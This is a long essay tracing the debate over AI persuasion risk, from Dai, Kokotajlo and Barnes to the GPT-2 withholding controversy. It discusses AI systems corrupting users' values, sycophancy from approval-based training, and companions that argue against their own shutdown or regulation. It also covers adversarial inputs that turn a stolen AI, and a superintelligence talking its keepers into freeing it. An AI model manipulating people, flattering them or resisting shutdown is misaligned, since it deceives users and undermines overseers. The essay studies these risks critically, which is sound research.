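The danger from arguments comes from selecting the most convincing one out of many. Suppose that one argument in ten thousand is both wrong and almost impossible to resist. Someone who hears twenty arguments about a moral question has a 0.2 per cent chance of hearing one of that kind. A machine that drafts a hundred thousand arguments and passes on the one it predicts will be most convincing will almost always have several among its drafts, and it can pick one without intending to deceive. This assumes that the machine can predict what will convince people, which was doubtful for a boxed AI with a single gatekeeper, but an assistant with millions of users would have far more to learn from.

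### Why attack might be easier than defence

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. He expected a world with many AIs, some pursuing their own goals and others serving particular owners. Each owner would have a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suited the owner, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily tell when they have succeeded. An attacker's AI can check whether the target now professes the intended values, or acts on them, and learn from the result. A defender's AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear how to train it to do this. The misleading but accurate statistic about tram injuries would get past most filters. People could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them.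 But they would then lose conversations that might improve their moral views.

The contest would also favour dogmatic people. Someone who is certain of a simple goal, such as the glory of their god, can tell an AI to block any message that might weaken their commitment to it. Someone who suspects their values need correcting can't use that defence, because the correction may have to come from outside.

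The attacker's advantage is real but probably smaller than Dai suggested. It is easy to record what people say straight after a conversation, but slower and more expensive to find out whether a change in their views lasts or affects what they do. Defenders also have some easy checks, such as software that tests whether a quotation is genuine, even if it can't judge a moral argument.

### Silence, and some replies

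In a comment under his own post, Dai asked why he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. He had raised it before, less prominently, with people working on machine learning safety, and most had not responded. He wondered whether they were too focused on narrow technical problems, afraid of bad publicity, too optimistic, or under pressure from badly designed institutions.

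One commenter had seen many discussions of the same concerns under other names, but agreed that it was productive to call them safety problems in humans. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, offered more ordinary explanations for the silence. He said that public writing takes time and that people who agree with a post usually say nothing, so he took silence as a weak sign of agreement. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about, though he admitted that papers on it felt harder to publish.

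Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and should often be able to notice when something is wrong. He expected snap moral judgements to fail badly in new environments. But explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to its training data. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both may err in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already overcome this safeguard, and he doubted it would hold against anything stronger. His examples show that the safeguard can fail, but not how often, since they leave out everyone who heard the same appeals and ignored them.

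Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, agreed with more of this than Dai's complaint suggests. He accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that it is much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate values. But he asked what comparing human error to a flawed classifier added, since the remedies look quite different. He called his disagreement with Dai about priorities mild, and thought he was better placed to work on alignment than on this problem. This puzzled Dai, who pointed out that nearly everyone qualified to work on the problem might excuse themselves in the same way.

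Another commenter noted that when a program calls a panda a gibbon, we can check by looking at the panda, but it was less clear what could make a person's values wrong if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer and relied on the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value you have only because a cosmic ray hit your brain has less claim on you than one you learned as a child or can defend with a deep argument. He thought values extended at random to alien situations were more like the cosmic-ray kind.

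His practical worry doesn't need a full theory of true values. People who leave a cult often decide, by their own later standards, that their judgement had gone wrong. But that test works only if people can recover, and if an AI changed everyone's values permanently, nobody would be left to object.

Shah also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research, in which he called these problems real and neglected but disagreed about the remedy. Dai had proposed that AI systems learn from idealised humans, imagined in a safe and familiar setting, and ignore real people's preferences where these had been corrupted. Shah said that in many circumstances he would rather trust real people, who have to live with the consequences. He hoped instead to train the people supervising AI to be more cautious and humble. He also asked why Dai singled out the corruption of values among all the things rival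 superintelligences might do to each other. Dai had replied on the forum that rival AIs might avoid open conflict by merging or bargaining. The terms would probably reflect each side's strength beforehand, and he expected the side with simple, certain goals to be stronger in a contest over values.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

In November 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3, Kokotajlo took up the idea of a contest over values. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause great suffering. He quoted Dai's prediction that people would one day give a system any conclusion and any audience, and get back the arguments for that conclusion that would most convince that audience. Dai's list of ways AI could end in disaster had also included "memetic warfare" that drives everyone insane. A meme here is any idea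 that spreads from person to person.

Kokotajlo thought that outcome unlikely. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined. He hadn't ruled out more extreme scenarios, but he thought even a small decline was worth knowing about. A society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve its other problems, including those from AI.

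He described four tools that resembled existing products. Analyzers help campaigners test and target their messages, as focus groups already do. Feeders, such as news feeds and search engines, choose what people see. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. Chatbots talk to the target directly. Coaches study a conversation and tell the user what to say next to persuade the other person. He also described two more speculative tools. One was a drug that makes people suggestible. The other was an adversarial example for AI systems, which he named the "Imperius Curse" after a spell in the Harry Potter books. An attacker who had stolen a copy of an AI could try inputs on it until one made it change sides.

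Kokotajlo gave many reasons to expect such tools to become powerful before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. Persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, and most of the tools already existed in weak form. They depended on large datasets and language models, both of which were improving fast. Language models had also made it easy to measure traits such as a person's ideology, so engineers could train a system to change those traits. Earlier propagandists had to learn from slow and unreliable signs of success, whereas software could learn constantly from a whole population.

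He also thought that persuasion could improve a lot, because some strategies take more practice than any human can get. He imagined a tool that had learned from millions of conversations how to fluster a certain kind of listener with a question about machine consciousness, sympathise, and then change the subject. A week later, half of those listeners would accept an argument for machine rights that normally convinced one in ten. He made up the numbers, and nobody had shown that such elaborate strategies exist.

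Kokotajlo's historical evidence was thin too. He noted that printing may have contributed to Europe's religious wars and radio to twentieth-century totalitarianism, but did not examine either case. He also believed that public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade, despite Wikipedia and search engines, but offered no measurements. Barnes, who shared many of his concerns, wrote a year later that most people who worried about such a decline had been wrong, and that social media probably hadn't increased polarisation. Kokotajlo knew there was an opposing case, and listed *Not Born Yesterday*, in which the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool, among the things he would read if he looked into the matter further.

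### Fewer and stronger ideologies

Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species competing in an ecosystem. He expected some to use persuasion tools to convert outsiders and to protect their own members from rival ideas. The balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools, but he thought larger groups would have more money and data to build better ones, and that the tools would improve with use. He therefore predicted that ideologies would rapidly become fewer and more powerful, and that fewer sects would break away because the tools would help to standardise belief.

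In the comments he added that people would willingly use the tools on themselves. Many might ask a program to make them more faithful to a religion or a political cause, though hardly anyone would ask it to make them devote their life to making paperclips. Since everyone is wrong about something, they would all strengthen some of their own mistakes.

Kokotajlo called this an existential risk factor, because it could make war more likely and cooperation harder just as society had to deal with advanced AI. He also argued that the important date is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, which could be well before any AI takes control. A steady decline in public reasoning might bring that date forward.

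He did not think the tools had to be very powerful. If one gave an idea a 10 per cent higher replication rate, he wrote, that would be "a big deal". Suppose the advantage compounds over ten rounds of spreading. The idea would then have

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times as many followers as it would have had without the tool.

That result requires unbounded growth and rivals that gain nothing. If half the population already holds an idea, its following can't multiply by 2.6. If two ideologies each start with half of a fixed population and only one has the tool, its share rises to about 72 per cent after ten rounds. If the other gets a tool that adds 8 per cent per round, the first ends up with only about 55 per cent. The tool also does little for an idea that is dying out. If a thousand people hold an idea and the number halves every round, only one person will still hold it after ten rounds. With a 10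 per cent advantage, two or three will.

Kokotajlo didn't say how long a round lasts. A joke might go through ten rounds in an afternoon, but a religion that passes mainly from parents to children would need about 250 years to do the same. His conclusion is most plausible for ideas that spread quickly and whose supporters keep better tools than their rivals for a long time.

He put the chance that persuasion tools mattered more than alignment at 5 per cent, and he doubted that his community could do much to prevent the harm, especially since many others were already warning about recommendation algorithms. He asked only that someone look into the matter more thoroughly than he had, and even a 5 per cent chance is enough to justify that.

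### Replies to Kokotajlo

Several readers accepted the general concern but questioned how the harm would happen. One suggested that the number of ideologies could stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would still harm debate and leave fewer sources of information that more than one side trusted. Kokotajlo agreed that he might have been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

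Another commenter didn't think the problem was specific to AI. The commenter argued that some values have always been easier to spread than others, and that any change in how people deliberate, including better education, can alter which ones spread. Someone promoting paperclip production would win fewer converts than someone promoting more normal human values, so the values that spread would probably resemble what people already believe. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips, but replied that technology might change faster than ideas could adapt to it, and that attractive beliefs are often false.

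One reader asked Kokotajlo which defences he expected to improve. The reader could think of only two for the long run: solving philosophy well enough for AIs to filter out arguments that are merely persuasive, or retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but for the near future he put some hope in Wikipedia, searchable records of what people had said, and perhaps structured debate.

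A more optimistic reader on the EA Forum argued that a few powerful groups may dominate a new medium at first, but that truth gains ground as more people use it, because most people want to know the truth and true claims are easier to defend. Kokotajlo answered that science, business and sports betting seem to reward accuracy, but religion and politics don't. This distinction is sensible, because a gambler who is wrong about a match loses money the same day, while a voter who is wrong about trade policy may never find out.

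About a year after the post appeared, a reviewer tried to turn it into predictions for the next two years. Kokotajlo said that was much too soon and that he had in mind something more like five years. This was the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he also doubted that chatbots would ever be very important, because he thought other kinds of persuasion tools were better and might always be.

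### Barnes on companions and assistants

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, gave chatbots a much larger role in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She based it heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, but did not claim to represent his views.

Barnes started from the evidence that people are hard to persuade. Evolution probably favoured people who could manipulate others and resist manipulation themselves, so it should have left few easy ways to control people. Political canvassing seemed to have little effect, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects she found for propaganda were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. The CIA's MKUltra programme had looked for methods of mind control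 without much success, although Barnes suspected that it was badly run.

Most of this evidence concerns short contact with strangers or the media. Barnes thought that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that persuaders rarely match them because personal attention takes so much time. Software could provide that attention cheaply, so an AI no more eloquent than a charming person might have a large effect on people who spent hours with it as a companion, assistant, tutor or therapist.

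The comparison with a partner is uncertain. People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, and partners, unlike chatbots, share a home and a circle of friends. Barnes acknowledged that good data were hard to find.

Barnes defined two levels of ability. To test for one of them, "highly competent persuasion", an experimenter tells someone that they will be talking to an AI, that it can produce realistic fake video, and that it may be lying. The person then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI reaches this level if there is about a 50 per cent chance that the person comes away trusting it more than any other source of information, and would keep choosing it for the next few days.

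"Moderately competent persuasion", which also has a probability of about 50 per cent, has two versions. In the first, the user forms an emotional bond with an AI companion after some months and wants to keep talking to it. The companion influences the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, in whatever direction its controller chooses. In the second, an AI assistant is so useful on everyday matters that the user trusts it more than friends on questions the user can't check. The user also lets it filter the news and becomes tied to that product.

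These definitions are about trust, so the AI doesn't have to win an argument. The trust doesn't have to last either, as long as the person comes back before it wears off. Trust in an assistant may begin reasonably, since someone who keeps getting good answers about train times and tax forms has some reason to expect good answers about foreign policy. But the people who trained the assistant could check its answers about train times much more easily than its answers about foreign policy.

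### Training on approval

Barnes argued that companies could build persuasive systems without meaning to. Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its answers. Anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, but judging whether it was correct may take an expert. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million people, at $20 an hour, to talk to an AI for ten minutes and then report their opinions. Finding experts to check as many explanations would be much harder.

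If a company trains its system on the approval of ordinary users, the system will tend to tell them what they want to hear. In the scenario Barnes considered most representative, assistants get the best ratings on divisive subjects by making a strong case for the user's existing opinion and a weak one for the other side.

This kind of persuasion mostly reinforces what people already believe. It would be of limited use to a government trying to convert its opponents, but it could make existing ideologies harder to leave, as Kokotajlo's reader had suggested. Good evidence about flattery by chatbots came only later, when many more people were using them.

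Barnes expected the most persuasive systems to have consequences much like those Kokotajlo had described. Ideologies now spread imperfectly, since children often drop their parents' beliefs and people sometimes encounter facts that contradict false ideas. Highly persuasive AI could weaken both checks, which would favor the ideologies whose followers try hardest to spread them. People would also fear manipulation by other groups' AI and would have more reason to isolate themselves and their children. At worst, Barnes thought, this could lead to stable authoritarian rule or to separate ideological camps that could not cooperate.

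She sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic futures. In the pessimistic one, 30 per cent of young single people have a regular AI companion within five years. Within ten years, companies facing unwelcome regulation have their AI companions tell users that they fear being shut down. In the optimistic future, most people prefer AIs that outside groups have certified as truthful, and authoritarian propaganda remains too clumsy to convince anyone.

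### How likely, and how bad

Barnes estimated a 15 per cent chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. She gave each kind of moderately competent persuasion a 30 per cent chance. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they weren't probabilities that anyone would build the systems or that a catastrophe would follow.

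The year's gap mattered because an AI capable of strategic planning might seek power for itself, with persuasion as just one of its methods. Barnes thought persuasion could plausibly come first because a model can learn it from conversations lasting minutes or hours, and can start by imitating skilled people. Strategic planning requires learning to act well over days or years.

Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than that from standard alignment failure. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe from alignment failure at 10 per cent would put the separate risk from persuasion at about 1 per cent. She also suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion. The two estimates are compatible because the first covers only persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment.

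By the time she published, Barnes thought she had paid too much attention to whether persuasion would arrive first. She thought the bigger danger might be that people would solve alignment in a narrow sense but couldn't stop persuasive AI from distorting their thinking about what they valued. This was close to Dai's original worry.

She favored better ways to identify manipulative systems, along with filters to help people avoid them. She thought these had to become popular early, because whoever controlled a sufficiently persuasive system could take over any later scheme for certifying the truth. She advised AI companies to forbid persuasive uses of their models and to avoid training on naive customer feedback.

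Dai thought Barnes had missed the hardest case, philosophy. People can say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them as easily as they can for any other. But there is little agreement on what makes one correct, so even experts can't do the checking that Barnes relied on in other fields.

Kokotajlo praised the post but thought it concentrated on exotic possibilities. He did not expect AI to meet even her moderate standard within five years. He described a more mundane scenario for 2026, in which AI had made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of slanted media. If an hour a week of slanted media had shifted people by two percentile points in 2020, similar media made with the latest tools would shift them by four. He thought this world would be really dangerous even without impressive chatbots. The two-point figure was only an example, though, and if the real effect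 were much smaller, it would still be small after doubling. Kokotajlo said he had no well-developed model and asked for research on how the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda had changed over time.

He also tested Barnes's idea that companions might campaign against regulation by asking GPT-3 five times about an imaginary bill to limit persuasive chatbots. By his count, it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. He tentatively concluded that chatbots might start arguing on their own behalf without a company telling them to, and that their training would then determine whether the behavior grew. Five short conversations are weak evidence, especially since his prompt had mentioned that some people thought chatbots deserved moral status.

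### The dispute over advertising

Commenters on Barnes's post disagreed most sharply about her statement that there were no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. One proposed direct-response marketing as a counterexample. It asks for an immediate purchase or sign-up, so sellers can show different versions of an advertisement to different customers and see straight away which brings in more money. Another commenter replied that rigorous studies find that advertising has tiny effects.

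The sceptic chose the most favourable large study he knew. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, which averaged 4 million users each. The typical campaign increased visits to the advertiser's site by 17 per cent and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8 per cent.

An 8 per cent increase is relative to a small number of buyers. If one person in a thousand would have bought the product anyway, the campaign produces 80 extra buyers for every million people. An experimenter would need about two and a half million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Johnson (2023), in *Inferno*, a later guide for experimenters, calls the effects of display advertising "tiny" and says that they therefore require large-scale experiments.

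The marketer's defender replied that most of the other studies concerned brand advertising, which aims to create a general impression rather than an immediate sale. The sceptic repeatedly asked for research showing large effects, but the defender named none and pointed only to the industry's long record of successful tests. Those tests can show that one advertisement sells more than another, but not how many customers would have bought the product anyway, unless some customers are shown no advertisement at all.

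The evidence therefore supports the sceptic, but it barely weakens Barnes's argument. She had already said that short contact with an untrusted source should persuade few people, and a banner advertisement is very short contact. The evidence is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's analyzers and feeders, which work partly through brief messages. He could reply that 80 extra buyers per million is worth having when the messages cost almost nothing, and that political opinions, unlike purchases, may build up over years of exposure, though he would need evidence for the second claim.

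Barnes's post reached some readers outside the forums. Jones and Bergen cited it alongside academic experiments when explaining how researchers in the field use the word "persuasion". It also remained a reference point on LessWrong, where *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* linked to it in April 2026 in a renewed discussion of whether anyone can manipulate people consistently.

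The table compares these models with the earlier fear of a superintelligence that talks its way to power.

| Threat model | Who persuades | By what route | What harm follows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and takeover (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | A superintelligent AI with its own goals | It talks its keepers or other people into giving it freedom and resources | People lose control of the future | Machines' social skill lags far behind their other abilities, or groups of gatekeepers reliably hold out |
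| Accidental corruption of values (Dai) | An AI that is trying to help | It offers appealing options and arguments in situations where human judgement is unreliable | People come to want or believe things they would once have rejected for good reasons | People usually notice bad arguments and recover, even in very unfamiliar situations |
| Deliberate corruption of values (Dai) | AIs with their own goals, or AIs working for rival owners | They learn which messages change the target's values | Values shift towards those of the best attacker, and dogmatic groups gain | Filters learn to recognise manipulation as fast as attackers improve |
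| Persuasion tools (Kokotajlo) | Ideological groups, governments and companies | They test and target messages, control feeds, and use chatbots or coaches | Ideologies become fewer or harder to leave, and society makes worse decisions | Effects stay tiny at scale, or rivals and defences gain as much as the leading groups |
| Companions and assistants (Barnes) | Whoever controls the system | They use trust that the system has built up over months of contact | Authoritarian rule becomes more stable, or society splits into isolated camps | Long-term users' opinions do not move towards those the system promotes |
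| Training on approval (Barnes) | An AI whose makers did not set out to persuade anyone | It learns that agreeable answers earn better ratings | Existing mistakes and divisions harden | Systems trained on users' ratings still correct them when they are wrong |

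## Warnings about automated propaganda and how researchers answered, 2018 to 2022

Readers outside the forums first encountered the concern about AI persuasion in its most ordinary form, as propaganda that people would produce with software. Almost three years before Kokotajlo described his persuasion tools, researchers from institutes close to the communities joined security specialists to warn governments about such propaganda. A year later, OpenAI withheld a language model partly because it might write convincing fake news, and many researchers accused the lab of seeking publicity.

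### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the next five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Twelve of its 26 authors worked at three organisations with close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, and Open Philanthropy. Three more, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had pledged $30 million in 2017. Most of the others came from outside this circle. Peter Eckersley worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Others worked at the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank), the cybersecurity firm Endgame and various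 universities.

The authors considered only cases in which a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to undermine someone else's security. This excluded both the possibility of an AI gaining power by persuading people and the accidental harms that worried Dai.

Brundage and colleagues discussed persuasion under "political security", together with surveillance and faked video. Their argument was mostly about labour. A fraudster who sends the same email to millions of people fools very few of them, while one who studies each victim fools more but can't reach many. Software that writes a tailored message for every target removes this trade-off, and they expected the same to happen with political messages. They imagined a campaign that sends personalised disinformation to individual voters in swing districts.

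Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generic message changes the mind of one reader in 10,000, while a tailored message changes one in 1,000 but takes a worker ten minutes to write. A million generic messages would win over 100 people. The worker could write 48 tailored messages in an eight-hour day and would probably win over nobody. Software that tailored a million messages would win over 1,000 people.

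This warning assumes that tailoring makes a political message much more effective, but the evidence for that came from research on phishing. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to match each user's interests, and many of the targets clicked on the link. People give up a political opinion much less readily than they click on a link out of curiosity.

Some of the attacks in the report can work without changing anyone's mind. A government could flood a channel with noise until people can no longer find real information in it. Once faked video is common, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is false. Brundage and colleagues argued that even if bots only reduced trust online, they would help movements that thrive on distrust, and authoritarian governments in particular.

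The paper said that nobody knew how far political bots succeeded in shaping opinion, though there was evidence that they helped to spread fake news. It expressed more confidence in defences run by social media companies, which could detect bots, make accounts harder to open, and limit how fast each account can post. Email companies already keep email usable in a similar way, by filtering out most spam.

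The publicity was less restrained. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* said the authors forecast an "unprecedented rise" in bots that manipulate elections, news and social media, and illustrated the story with a military drone. In it, Brundage called it troubling but necessary to consider superhuman hacking, surveillance and persuasion, as well as abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour". That second idea had little to do with Yudkowsky's gatekeeper. A mediocre automated writer might let a propagandist do harm that a brilliant human writer could not, because it could produce far more text for very little money.

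The timing helped the report find an audience. It came out within a week of the American indictment of thirteen Russians and the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, for interfering in the 2016 election. A month later, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Both stories made online manipulation a matter of public concern, though neither was evidence about machine-written propaganda. Paid staff wrote the Russian posts, and many researchers doubted that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles had swayed many voters. Officials had already begun to take an interest in malicious uses of AI, and Brundage and colleagues could cite a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report.

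### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

Brundage and colleagues had also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. AI researchers at the time usually put their code and trained models online for anyone to download. Brundage later moved to OpenAI, which announced a model on 14 February 2019 that it would not share in full.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the larger ones because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the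 decision was right.

To show what GPT-2 could do, OpenAI gave it the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued the story for several paragraphs, describing the unicorns as four-horned and inventing a biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the best account of how OpenAI reached its decision. It draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered colleagues asking him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, in an airport, he used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for his colleagues,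 taking care not to pick only the best.

Cameron also gave a reason for withholding GPT-2 that had little to do with the model's own dangers. He expected progress to continue, and he thought researchers who waited until caution was essential would not be ready to change their habits. The decision was partly symbolic. Google researchers had just mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a similar design, so OpenAI also wanted to act before another laboratory released such a model in the usual way and left nothing to withhold.

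### The charge of hype

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language were mostly hostile. They saw a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, with no important new method, and concluded that OpenAI was being secretive to get into the news. Howard thought they had missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the results and a tool's social effects don't depend on whether its algorithm is new.

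Whether GPT-2 was a large advance depended on the test. One researcher joked on Twitter that it must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record for predicting Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, lowering the score, called perplexity, from 18.3 to about 17.5. Lower is better. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman chose a different test, in which a program predicts a word that depends on a long preceding passage. The best score on that test had dropped from 99 to 8.6, and people score between about 1 and 2. The second test is more relevant to worries about fake articles, since an article has to hold together for longer than a sentence.

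Shevlane observed that OpenAI could hardly have avoided the accusation, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and other researchers hear a claim to scientific credit. OpenAI made this worse by briefing journalists before most scientists could try the model, while it was looking for investors. The EFF, one of whose employees had helped write the 2018 report, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the laboratory for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

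The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, since its staff said they meant to start a debate. The interviews do not support the stronger charge that OpenAI invented the danger to advertise a product. Cameron described real alarm inside the laboratory and said his colleagues had expected a hostile reception, though he had a stake in the events he was recalling.

### Would secrecy have helped?

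In a broadcast discussion that VentureBeat covered, Amanda Askell and Brundage defended OpenAI, saying the laboratory was not confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, answered that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious users, who could rebuild it from the published paper.

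Howard estimated that rented computers could train a model similar to OpenAI's in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error, and that someone willing to wait ten months could do it for around $20,000. A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily afford that. Keeping the model secret would therefore stop small groups, including many who might build defences, but only delay the most dangerous users. Howard also valued the delay, however. Computer security researchers normally give others time to prepare before publishing a flaw, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

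Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued for release in "OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model", an essay in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. He argued that knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let teenagers do the same, and society learned to be sceptical. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user, but he had linked to the wrong set. He later added a correction that the model's unselected output was much closer to the showcased stories.

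The comparison with Photoshop works less well for text, because people never took a typed statement as proof the way they took a photograph before Photoshop. GPT-2 threatened the assumption that a thousand different comments come from roughly a thousand people, which was Zelikman's main concern. American campaigners against net neutrality rules had sent regulators huge numbers of fake public comments, which could be spotted because they followed almost identical templates. A language model could make each one different. Telling readers that such comments exist doesn't help them find the fakes, and may lead them to dismiss real ones.

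Zelikman conceded that big companies and governments could build their own model, and he expected a public copy within months. He still defended OpenAI because the delay gave legislators some time and he thought researchers should practise on a low-stakes case. This was close to Cameron's private reasoning. It is a better argument for withholding GPT-2 than the model's direct danger, but it depends on other laboratories cooperating.

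### The copies

In May 2019 OpenAI began to describe its policy as "staged release", meaning that it would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watch what people did with each. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while other researchers were building their own versions.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Grover to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. Participants in their experiment rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was keeping such models from researchers, because adversaries would eventually build better ones and nobody would have a defense. His team released programs to detect Grover's articles and gave the largest writing model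 to researchers who asked for it by email. Shevlane objected that handing out a thousand machine guns with a thousand bulletproof vests would not make the world safer. Zellers agreed about the guns but replied that researchers, at least, should be able to examine them. He also accepted that a detector helps only if websites use it and readers care about the result.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 with about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called to explain how propagandists might use it. Leahy was impressed but still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, who told him that the model probably wouldn't do much harm. But Shlegeris argued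 that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems, and that researchers should get used to giving one another time to be careful. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. The communities' older worry about superintelligence thus underlay the public argument about fake news, and it persuaded Leahy when the warning about propaganda had not.

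On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had released a full-sized copy. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Google had given them computing worth about $500,000. Their first model was their best, and they wasted most of the computing on later attempts. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate GPT-2 for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. Users could, for instance, ask for text in the style of a forum about conspiracy theories.

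### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to its unreleased models. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written, and 72 per cent of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. The result shows that readers could mistake the model's output for journalism, but not that the articles changed anyone's opinion.

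Readers found articles by larger versions of GPT-2 only modestly more credible. When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, it reported average credibility scores of 6.91 out of 10 for that model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could train GPT-2 further to write in support of particular extreme ideologies.

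Machine-written text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI estimated that the available detectors were right roughly 90 to 96 per cent of the time, and that a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time for both kinds of post catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 human posts, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. At 99.9 per cent, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. Propagandists could also retrain a model to evade the detector.

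One of the five conclusions that Synced (2019) listed from the final announcement was that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only weak evidence against the more urgent warnings of February. Nobody outside a few laboratories could download a full-sized model until late August, about eleven weeks before the announcement, and a competent influence operation would have tried to hide its use of one. Propagandists may also have had no need for GPT-2, since they could already pay people to write posts, and its output needed so much sorting that it saved them little work.

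### From open models to controlled access

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. A malicious user had to wait between four and seven months to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Several companies went along with OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which was committed to open models, held back its own larger version. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it thought they exaggerated the risk. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published only the code, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Over the following year, Google, Microsoft and Facebook each withheld at least one model.

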